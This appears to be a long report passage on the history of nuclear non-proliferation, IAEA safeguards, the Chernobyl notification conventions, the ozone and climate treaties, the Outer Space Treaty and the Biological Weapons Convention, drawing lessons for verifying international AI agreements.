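
The campaign to stop more countries from getting the bomb moved more slowly. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, raised the issue at the United Nations in 1958. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted the "Irish resolution", which called for a treaty barring nuclear states from handing over control of their weapons and other states from acquiring any. The resolution was not binding, but it set out the bargain in a few lines, and no disaster had prompted it.

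China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made the problem more urgent. Serious negotiations began the next year, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968. It entered into force in March 1970, almost twelve years after Aiken's first proposal.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards. In return, members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the nuclear states promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith, though the treaty sets no deadline.

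Fear played a part here too, but it was a long-standing fear of particular countries. Fischer writes that the main Soviet aim was to keep an eye on West Germany. The Germans and the Japanese worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and they resented that their competitors in America, Britain and France would face no compulsory inspection.

Negotiators won them over by limiting what inspectors could see. Normally, inspectors would visit only agreed points inside plants that the government had declared. There was also trade pressure to join, because once the treaty was in force, the United States could no longer legally send fuel to reactors in West Germany, Italy and Belgium unless those countries accepted full safeguards. All three ratified in 1975, and Japan followed in 1976.

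Patient negotiation produced the IAEA, its inspection system and most of the NPT, while the Cuban missile crisis sped up the test ban and probably helped change Soviet policy on safeguards. No crisis in these years produced a working method of verification from scratch.

### How safeguards work

Under safeguards, a country declares all its nuclear material and keeps records of what enters and leaves each plant. Inspectors check these records by counting and weighing items and taking samples for a laboratory to analyze. They also put seals on material that should not move and monitor it with cameras.

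The IAEA sets two main targets for this work. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should be able to detect that a significant quantity is missing. It is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials inside used reactor fuel, and a year for uranium that would need further enrichment.

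Suppose a country declares 20 sealed cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. It secretly empties four of them, which gives it 8 kg, and refills them with something of the same weight. Inspectors who only counted the cans would notice nothing, so they also choose some at random and measure the radiation. If they measure eight, the chance that they miss all four fakes is

16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × … × 9/13 ≈ 0.10

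They therefore have about a 90% chance of catching the theft. Because this is separated plutonium, they should check about once a month.

Even monthly inspections may be too infrequent. The IAEA estimates that a country could turn plutonium oxide into bomb parts in one to three weeks, so if it took the cans the day after a visit, it might have a weapon before the next one. Large plants are even harder to monitor. A factory that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose track of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody stole any. Cameras and continuous monitoring help with both problems. But safeguards work mostly by making a government expect to be caught, and they can't physically stop it from taking the material.

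### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq ratified the NPT in October 1969 and let inspectors visit the plants it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq had a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the secret work had gone on at Tuwaitha, which inspectors had been visiting, in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

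The limits that had persuaded Germany and Japan to join had also allowed Iraq to hide its weapons work. The timeliness goal mattered too, because inspectors checked declared reactor fuel only about twice a year. In 1990 Iraq started a rushed plan to take highly enriched uranium out of that fuel, but the war interrupted it.

The IAEA already had the right to ask for "special inspections" at sites a country had not declared, but it had not used that right to look for secret plants. Its board reaffirmed the right in 1992. The next year the agency asked to inspect two sites in North Korea, which refused and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

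In 1997 the board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each country can sign with the agency. It changed safeguards in several ways:

- Countries declare much more, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges.
- Inspectors can visit other buildings at a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there.
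- They can take samples of dust, soil or water, in which a laboratory may find traces of secret enrichment.

With these rights, inspectors would have been much more likely to notice the undeclared work at Tuwaitha, though they would still have needed a tip from an intelligence service to find Iraq's remote sites. The protocol is voluntary. It is now in force in more than 140 countries, but not in Iran, which applied it provisionally for a time and then stopped.

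In Iraq's case, a shock improved an institution that already existed, the IAEA. Even then, the new rules took six years to agree, and each country had to accept them separately. The IAEA was able to act at all because it had trained inspectors, laboratories and a board that could approve a new standard without renegotiating the NPT.

### The result by 2026

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were six or seven, depending on how one counts India, which had tested a single device, and Israel, which has never confirmed having weapons. In 2026 there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

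The NPT does not fully explain why fewer countries built nuclear weapons than Kennedy had forecast. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and in the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons work. Kennedy was also arguing for a test ban when he made his forecast, so he had a reason to choose alarming numbers. But the treaty made restraint easier, because a country that gave up the bomb could check through the IAEA that its neighbours were doing the same. Without inspections, more governments would probably have kept open the option of building one.

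India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice, so a country can acquire nuclear technology as a member and then leave.

The unequal bargain has held up poorly. The treaty still has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), but they have failed to agree on a final document at three review conferences in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how the latest one ended on 22 May. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran must never have nuclear weapons. Iran objected to that sentence and to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities,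 which were under IAEA safeguards. The five recognised nuclear states disagreed about much, but worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their own arsenals.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and later proposed that both sides keep to the limits for another year. At the review conference, Russia and China urged the United States to accept. The United States wanted talks that included China, but China said it had no interest in them.

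Arms control between the largest nuclear powers has weakened faster than the rules against spreading nuclear weapons. New START had an expiry date and only two members. The NPT's members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and it has a permanent inspectorate that many countries want to keep. But Kimball (2026) warns in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that countries are much better at praising the treaty than at carrying it out.

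### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say the technologies are too different. Hatz replies that the comparison can still supply useful concepts, make ambitious proposals thinkable and show what would not work. That is true but a low standard, since almost any history can teach something by contrast. A government designing AI regulation or treaties needs to know which parts of the nuclear system would work for AI.

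The most promising nuclear precedent for AI is control of a scarce physical input. Frontier models need large numbers of advanced chips, much as bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, and only a few companies can make those chips. Chips can be counted and tracked. Supplying them only to countries that accept inspection would give countries a reason to agree to it, as American reactor fuel did in the 1970s. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden chips are harder to find than hidden nuclear material. Knowing where chips are also doesn't reveal what people are doing with them.

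Accounting for the models themselves would be much harder. The thief in the plutonium example had to leave a gap or a fake can, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector could find everything in order after the theft. AI also has no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium, because a model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

Inspectors of nuclear weapons can often rely on a physical measurement that both sides accept. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No measurement of an AI model can yet settle a comparable dispute about what it will do. This is a reason to limit things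 that outsiders can observe, as the test ban did, even if those limits leave out something important.

AI treaties face almost the same conflict between openness and security as nuclear treaties did. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would identify military targets, and West Germany feared that they would take industrial secrets. Leicht similarly worries that verification could expose a model's weights. Limiting inspectors' access might win agreement, as it did in 1971, but under those limits inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

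The Baruch Plan's sequencing problem also applies to AI. If the United States offered to stop at its current level while China revealed its data centres, China would probably see the offer as an attempt to preserve an American lead. According to one study in Hatz's review, the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from catching up. The United States and China have no similar shared view of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

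Other differences make AI harder to control:

- **Ownership:** Governments ran the early nuclear programmes. Private companies build most frontier models, so a treaty would work only if governments could make those companies comply.
- **Usefulness:** Most countries can do without plutonium. AI already has uses throughout the economy, so strict limits would cost far more.
- **Visible danger:** Everybody could see what had happened to Hiroshima. People still disagree about how dangerous AI is.
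- **A natural limit:** Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, extra bombs add little. Nobody knows of a level at which a country would have enough AI.

The greatest difference between controlling nuclear weapons and controlling AI may be the time available. The IAEA needed eleven years, from 1957 to 1968, to develop safeguards for most kinds of nuclear plant. If forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 are even roughly right, an AI agency that developed at that pace would be far too late. A new agency would have to start with checks that already work, such as counting chips.

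Some researchers are more hopeful about verification. One study that Hatz covers argues that AI could become about as manageable as nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrated on hardware and engineers developed the methods in advance. That work could begin before Washington and Beijing trust each other. Two friendly governments could first agree to inspect one data centre, much as the IAEA began with one small reactor in Japan.

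## Treaties prepared before the shock: nuclear accidents and the ozone layer

The IAEA spent years preparing for a serious nuclear accident before a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. It had published voluntary guidelines on how governments should warn and help one another. Within five months of the explosion, governments had turned much of that material into two treaties. The ozone agreements developed in a similar way. States signed a framework convention in March 1985, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that May, and governments agreed binding limits in 1987.

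### Guidelines after Three Mile Island

Four Nordic countries signed an agreement with the IAEA in 1963 on helping each other after radiation accidents. A worldwide version proved unattainable, so in 1967 the agency circulated model agreements for governments to copy, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 revived interest. In 1982, 44 of the 56 countries that answered an IAEA questionnaire said they might need outside help with a major accident.

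The United States, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed drafting a convention. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) recounts that others expected this to take too long and preferred to write advisory rules first, which negotiators might use later.

The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) set out practical terms for foreign help. The country asking for help would direct the operation on its territory, pay the costs unless the helpers waived them, and protect the helpers from lawsuits. Two governments could adopt these terms in advance or during an emergency.

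The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), on warning other countries, followed a year later. Experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, had worked on them, thinking mainly of power stations near borders. Their practical test was whether the emergency zone around a plant, where officials might have to shelter or evacuate people, extended into a neighbouring country. Chernobyl would not have met that test because it was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest foreign country, but the guidelines' general definition of a reportable accident did cover it. As with Britain's influenza plan, the planners had pictured a different emergency, but this time most of what they wrote was still usable.

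### From the explosion to the treaties

The main steps in 1986 were these:

- **26 April:** The reactor explodes.
- **28 April:** Monitors at a Swedish nuclear power station detect fallout, and that evening Moscow announces an accident.
- **14 May:** Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, calls for an international system for the safe development of nuclear power.
- **21 May:** The IAEA's board decides to convene experts to draft agreements on notification and assistance.
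- **21 July to 15 August:** Experts from 62 countries meet in Vienna and agree both texts.
- **22 September:** The board sends the texts to a special session of the agency's General Conference.
- **26 September:** The conference adopts both conventions, and 50 countries sign them that day.

The notification convention took effect on 27 October and the assistance convention the following February. Each needed the consent of only three states, and a state could consent by signature alone. Argentina's delegate found these terms alarming, but they avoided the long wait for ratifications that the Pandemic Agreement now faces.

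The IAEA opened its technical review of the accident on 25 August (Gittus, *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting*), ten days after the experts finished. The haste that Romano criticises in crisis laws did little harm here, because a government's duty to warn its neighbours doesn't depend on why the reactor exploded.

Preparation alone had not been enough to get the conventions adopted. According to the minutes attached to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the American delegate said his government had put forward a proposal in 1981, but that other countries had not been ready to adopt such conventions until Chernobyl.

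### What a government must report

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires states to report accidents at reactors, fuel plants and waste facilities, or during the transport of nuclear fuel and some other radioactive material. The duty applies if radioactive material has escaped, or probably will, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state (text reproduced by Singapore's Centre for International Law).

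The government must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what has happened, when and where. It must also "promptly" send them whatever it knows that could help them limit the harm, and keep this information up to date. The convention gives no deadline in hours for either step.

Much of this came from the guidelines, sometimes almost word for word.

| | Guidelines, January 1985 | Convention, September 1986 |
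|---|---|---|
| Which accidents | Releases that might cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" | Almost the same wording |
| Practical test | The plant's emergency zone extends across the border | None |
| Whom to tell | Neighbouring states | The IAEA and any state that may be affected |
| Contact points | Available 24 hours a day | Available continuously |
| Details to send | Nature of the accident, release, weather, radiation readings, protective measures | Much the same list, with more detail |
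| Joint planning | Shared plans, exercises and compatible protective measures | Left to separate agreements |

The new convention was better suited to an accident like Chernobyl because it covered distant countries as well as neighbours. But the negotiators removed the one practical test of which accidents had to be reported, and didn't replace it. The Netherlands argued that any accident serious enough to set off a large emergency response outside the plant should count. Switzerland, Canada and Portugal complained that nobody had defined "radiological safety significance". As a result, the government with the most to hide is the first to judge whether it has to report an accident. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness in its definition of a critical safety incident, since OpenAI's models could attack another company without clearly meeting that definition.

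The negotiators spent much of their four weeks debating whether to include accidents with nuclear weapons, which the guidelines had not settled. Most countries wanted to include them, but until the day before the final session the American delegate had instructions to oppose any mention of them. The compromise was a short article under which governments "may" report other accidents. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to do so voluntarily.

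The convention also has no penalty for a country that stays silent about an accident, and a country can opt out of having a court or arbitrator settle disputes. Neither convention makes the country that caused an accident pay for the damage abroad. Western European governments put their losses from Chernobyl at hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly in contaminated food, and the Soviet Union refused to consider compensation. Luxembourg's delegate pointed out that a country could cause an accident, help a neighbour it had contaminated, and then ask that neighbour to pay for the help.

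### Whether the guidelines made the difference

The guidelines were the basis for the notification convention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). Australia's delegate called the IAEA staff's drafts "invaluable".

Governments would probably still have agreed on a duty to warn each other without the earlier work, because the core of that duty fits into a few paragraphs and fallout had just crossed most of Europe. The earlier work probably saved more time on the assistance convention. Governments have to agree on who commands a foreign team, who pays for it and who compensates people it injures. Ministers frightened by an accident would probably struggle to settle these questions from scratch, and the guidelines already had an answer to each.

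But the guidelines had not made the Soviet Union report the accident in April, although its own experts had helped write them. When a reporter asked Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, what a treaty would have changed, he replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". If governments had negotiated the convention proposed in 1982, Moscow might have had a legal duty to report. But the head of the Soviet delegation maintained that officials had been slow because they had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country. If that was true, a duty that depended on their own assessment would not have helped much.

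### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, and three reactors melted down. Selma Kuş, writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 87* (2011), called the accident the first serious test of the international law made since Chernobyl.

Japan told the IAEA within hours that it had declared an emergency at the Fukushima plant, whereas the Soviet Union had waited more than two days to announce the Chernobyl accident. The contact points worked, but Japan's faster notice is weak evidence that the convention made a difference. Japan had a free press and television cameras were filming the plant, so the government could hardly have hidden the accident for long.

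The information that followed was less satisfactory. The IAEA mostly passed on what Japan told it, and its director general, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for more. That September, governments expanded the agency's role to include analysing accidents as they unfold and forecasting how they might develop.

The undefined threshold also caused trouble. In April the plant's operator released more than 10,000 tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had not received proper warning. Japan said the water would not do significant harm beyond its borders. If so, the convention did not require Japan to warn anyone.

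Governments also gave the public conflicting advice. Japan evacuated people within 20 km of the plant, while the United States told its citizens to stay 80 km away. The 1985 guidelines had recommended that neighbouring countries agree compatible protective measures in advance, but the negotiators left this out of the convention. Including it might not have helped, since Japan and the United States do not share a border, but the recommendation was meant to prevent this kind of disagreement.

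Secretive governments are a harder test of the duty to report nuclear accidents. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which researchers traced to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that its plant was responsible. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to harm anyone, so even a government that admitted the release could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

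The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, and almost as many have joined the assistance convention. The two conventions' main achievement is probably a working list of whom to call and what to tell them. This helps governments that want to cooperate much more than it constrains those that don't.

### The ozone layer before and after the hole

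In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and international talks began in 1982.

By March 1985 governments had agreed on the Vienna Convention but not on any limits on CFCs. The United States and its allies wanted every country to ban CFC sprays, which they had largely done already. The European Community wanted to cap CFC production capacity, and its own factories had capacity to spare. Each side was proposing a rule that would require little change from it. The convention therefore committed governments only to do research, share information and meet again, and it set out how to add protocols. In a separate resolution, they asked for talks on CFCs to resume, aiming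 to agree a protocol by 1987.

Two months later, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that the springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third or more in roughly a decade. Existing models had predicted much smaller losses. The report shocked scientists and the public, but nobody had yet established the cause.

Negotiations resumed in December 1986, and 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Research flights over Antarctica that August and September found strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was causing the ozone hole, but too late to shape most of the text. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks had relied on global models, not the hole. The hole almost certainly increased public pressure for an agreement, but the protocol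 was not simply a reaction to a disaster the way the Chernobyl conventions were.

The Vienna Convention didn't take effect until September 1988, a year after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so the convention's legal force can't explain how quickly they agreed. The work around it helped, including a group of negotiators who knew the subject, a record of where they disagreed and a date for trying again. Without these, governments would probably still have agreed to limit CFCs, but perhaps a few years later.

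### Tightening limits without a new treaty

The original Montreal Protocol required rich countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century. Those limits would not have saved the ozone layer, but the members could tighten them.

They can do this in two ways. An *adjustment* changes the limit or deadline for a chemical that the protocol already covers. If the members try but fail to agree unanimously, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group, the richer and the developing countries. The change takes effect about six months after formal notice and binds every member without ratification. An *amendment* adds new chemicals or duties, and binds only the countries that ratify it.

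Suppose a rich country used 100 tonnes of CFCs in 1986. This is how much it could have used in 1996 under each set of rules:

| Rules agreed in | Allowed in 1996 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80 tonnes |
| London, 1990 | 50 tonnes |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None, apart from a few essential uses |

Both changes to these limits were adjustments. The protocol requires scientific reviews at least every four years, and these gave governments reasons to make the changes. In practice the members have always agreed unanimously, but a reluctant country may have been more willing to compromise because it knew the others could outvote it.

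Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the protocol covers. Scientists expect the ozone above Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level in about 2066.

The EU can update the threshold in its AI Act in a similar way. States find it much harder to give one another this power by treaty, and they did so for CFCs only within a narrow field where they could measure what each country made and sold.

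### A draft that waited for Kigali

Companies replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs too.

Chatham House uses this as its main example of an off-the-shelf agreement. It says a fully drafted, American-led amendment was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it, and that having the draft ready sped up the final deal. It also credits informal talks in which countries could try out ideas without committing to an official position.

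The HFC amendment to the Montreal Protocol is a good but imperfect example of early preparation. Small island states and the North American countries began proposing amendments in 2009, and India, China and others resisted for years. Chinese and American leaders agreed to work together on HFCs in 2013, and by 2015 there were four competing proposals, including one from India. The earlier drafts had settled the basic method, which was to add HFCs to the existing protocol and reduce them in stages. Negotiators still had to bargain over the most important numbers, and the final text gave most developing countries until 2024 to freeze their use of HFCs, and India and several others until 2028.

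The people who drafted the proposals for the Kigali Amendment kept reintroducing them for seven years, and governments agreed once the largest countries had changed their minds. No disaster prompted the agreement. The amendment took effect in January 2019.

### Whether ozone was just an easy problem

Sceptics say the Montreal Protocol succeeded because the problem was easy. They argue that only a few companies made CFCs and that industry had substitutes it could adopt cheaply. If the sceptics are right, the years of preparation contributed little to the treaty's success.

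The claim about substitutes is only half right. In 1987 spray-can makers could already use other gases, but nobody was producing large quantities of substitutes for the CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. DuPont, the biggest producer of CFCs, had stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986. In early March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after a major scientific review, the company said it would stop making CFCs. The prospect of limits helped bring substitutes to market, and their availability then made stricter limits possible.

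The low cost of acting explains more. American officials estimated that the benefits to the United States, mainly from preventing skin cancer, would be more than a hundred times the cost. On those figures, the country would have gained even by acting alone, which gave it a strong reason to act. Other governments were less convinced at first.

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and a small group of other firms made most of the rest, so governments could watch a few factories instead of millions of refrigerator owners. The large producers also expected to sell the replacement chemicals.

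But nearly all of this was already true in March 1985, when governments failed to agree on any limits. The industry's companies and chemicals had changed little two and a half years later. The easy economics can explain why a strong agreement was possible, but its timing also depended on the new science, the alarm over ozone loss in Antarctica and a negotiation that was ready to restart.

### The climate convention

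Governments tried the same approach on climate change. In May 1992 they adopted a framework convention under which rich countries would aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but it set no binding limits. The convention took effect in March 1994, at an earlier stage of the problem than most treaties do.

Countries did not agree on limits until December 1997, when the Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to cut their emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels. It did not take effect until 2005. The United States never ratified it, and it set no limits for China or India. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. The world now emits about two-thirds more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1992. The convention made countries report their emissions and kept them negotiating. Emissions might have risen even more without it, but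 there has been no fall comparable to the one in CFCs.

The climate convention had a framework, a forum and regular scientific reports, just as the ozone agreements did. The largest difference was the cost of the limits. In the 1990s almost every country depended on fossil fuels for electricity, transport and industry, and for most of these uses there was no cheap alternative. The benefits of cutting emissions also went largely to other countries and later generations, whereas Americans could expect protecting the ozone layer to prevent skin cancers among themselves.

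The ozone negotiators also gave countries better reasons to join. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a company couldn't easily escape the rules by moving to one of them. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' additional costs, which helped persuade China and India to join. The climate convention had no such trade restrictions, and its members never agreed on a general voting rule, so a few objectors could hold up a decision. Better rules would probably have helped, but the high cost of cutting emissions gave governments little reason to accept them. The ozone negotiators could get strict rules partly because the cuts were affordable.

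AI shares features with both problems. A few companies build frontier models, as a few made CFCs, but a country that gives up a powerful model can't replace it with a harmless one that does the same work. An early framework convention on AI would therefore more likely lead to limits on specific dangerous practices that companies can cheaply give up than to a cap on frontier development. If safer methods later became cheap, members could tighten those limits, provided the convention let them do so without negotiating a new treaty.

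## Treaties signed before the technology matured: outer space and biological weapons

Governments signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, while the technologies they covered were still developing. Nobody had put a nuclear weapon in orbit. Several countries had already made biological weapons, but biologists were only beginning to learn how to move genes between organisms. If governments find it easier to agree before they know which countries a technology will favour, these treaties should be examples. But neither treaty let inspectors into the places where a country would be most likely to cheat.

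### Keeping bombs out of orbit

In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb 400 km above the Pacific. The test, called Starfish Prime, damaged or destroyed about a third of the two dozen satellites then in orbit.

*Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) uses declassified records to show how President Kennedy's advisers debated a ban on nuclear weapons in space. Defence officials feared that foreign inspectors would learn about America's new spy satellites, which were run by an agency whose existence was secret. The United States also could not detect a bomb in orbit. The advisers unanimously recommended opposing a ban. Kennedy overruled them and asked how well the United States could detect such weapons by itself, without inspections.

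The Soviet Union had refused to discuss space separately unless the United States gave up its missile bases abroad. It dropped this condition after signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. In September a Soviet diplomat privately told an American official that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspections. The American replied that his government would not insist on them, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, soon proposed a ban at the United Nations. On 17 October the General Assembly unanimously called on all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space.

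Although not binding, the resolution had settled the main point by the time both governments submitted draft treaties on 16 June 1966. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. The United States accepted the wider version, and negotiators finished the text in December. The treaty took effect in October 1967.

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans countries from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. They may still send missiles through space, spy from it and put conventional weapons in orbit. The treaty lets countries visit one another's bases on the Moon, though none existed when it was signed, but gives them no right to inspect satellites. A country can ask to watch another's launches, but the other country only has to consider the request.

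Both superpowers wanted the ban partly because bombs in orbit were not very useful. A satellite passes over its target only at certain times and is hard to repair, whereas a missile on the ground is always ready and costs less. They also wanted space to be safe for spy satellites and astronauts. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy, American plans for satellites that could drop nuclear bombs never got beyond the design stage.

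The Soviet Union developed a weapon that would enter orbit and come down on its target before completing a full circuit. As The Space Review explains, events in 1967 forced President Johnson's administration to decide what would count as a violation of the Outer Space Treaty, and it concluded that a partial orbit did not. The Soviet Union abandoned the system within twenty years and never put a warhead in orbit. It may have refrained because of the treaty, or because a full orbit would have added little.

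### A suspected Russian weapon

In the 59 years of the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, no country is known to have broken it. But in 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which President Putin denied. That April, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the ban.

In November 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency repeated the accusation (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). On 23 November German media reported that Russia had built a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S several years earlier, was storing it near Moscow and could launch it within 60 days. Russia's embassy in Berlin called the reports propaganda and said that Russia strictly observes the treaty.

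The public evidence is thin. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, points out that the German stories variously say Russia "could" launch the satellite and that it "apparently plans" to, so readers can't tell how confident the intelligence analysts were. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, sees no evidence that Russia is putting anything nuclear in orbit, according to Cole (2026), in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*

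Nobody has the right to look inside a satellite to check for banned weapons. In the 1960s American officials thought their tracking systems were good enough to support a ban, but tracking a satellite doesn't reveal what it carries. The US military planned a spacecraft that could approach other satellites and perhaps carry radiation detectors, but cancelled it during the Vietnam War before it flew.

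Porteous thinks better sensors have removed the technical obstacle and the remaining problem is political. This may be too optimistic, because radiation weakens with the square of distance. A detector ten metres from a warhead receives a hundred times as much radiation as one a hundred metres away, so an inspecting spacecraft would have to fly very close to a satellite whose owner might object. The Secure World Foundation's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) recommends combining several methods, including inspections at launch sites, without reopening the treaty.

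The military value of a nuclear weapon in orbit has grown since 1967. Cotterell's *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* (2026) reports that about 15,800 working satellites now orbit the Earth. Most are in low orbits, where one nuclear explosion could disable thousands. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) argues that Russia sees destroying American satellites as part of its plan for nuclear war.

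The negotiators of the Outer Space Treaty in the 1960s were thinking mainly of nuclear bombs that would fall on cities, but they wrote the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit broadly enough to cover one meant for satellites. If Russia launches such a weapon, it will break a clear rule that it says it accepts. Without the treaty, other governments would have to argue that the weapon should be illegal when it was already in orbit. But the rule can't stop the launch, and Russia can veto any response by the Security Council.

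### Giving up germ weapons

Several countries had biological weapons programmes during and after the Second World War, although the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of such weapons. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, which armies valued more, so that governments could ban at least one of the two.

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, without asking for anything in return. His officials considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The officials also worried that germs could give poorer countries a cheap weapon of mass destruction, so the United States had little to gain by showing how well such weapons worked.

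The Soviet Union accepted a separate ban in March 1971, and that August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment for using them as weapons. The ban depends on purpose, not on a list of germs, so it also covers germs that scientists could not yet make when the treaty was written. At talks in August 2026, the chairman pointed to recent reports of researchers using AI to design viruses unknown in nature. The convention already forbids governments from making such viruses as weapons. By contrast, California's AI bill SB 1047 relied on a training-cost threshold of $100 million, which DeepSeek made look outdated within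 months.

But purpose is hard to check. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, and a defensive laboratory may need to keep the germs it is defending against. The convention created no inspection body. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. A 1969 British draft would have had the UN secretary-general investigate alleged attacks, but the superpowers left out that provision.

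### The Soviet programme

Within about two years of signing the convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons under the cover of civilian drug and vaccine research. The whole Soviet programme, which employed perhaps 60,000 people at its height, prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in weapons.

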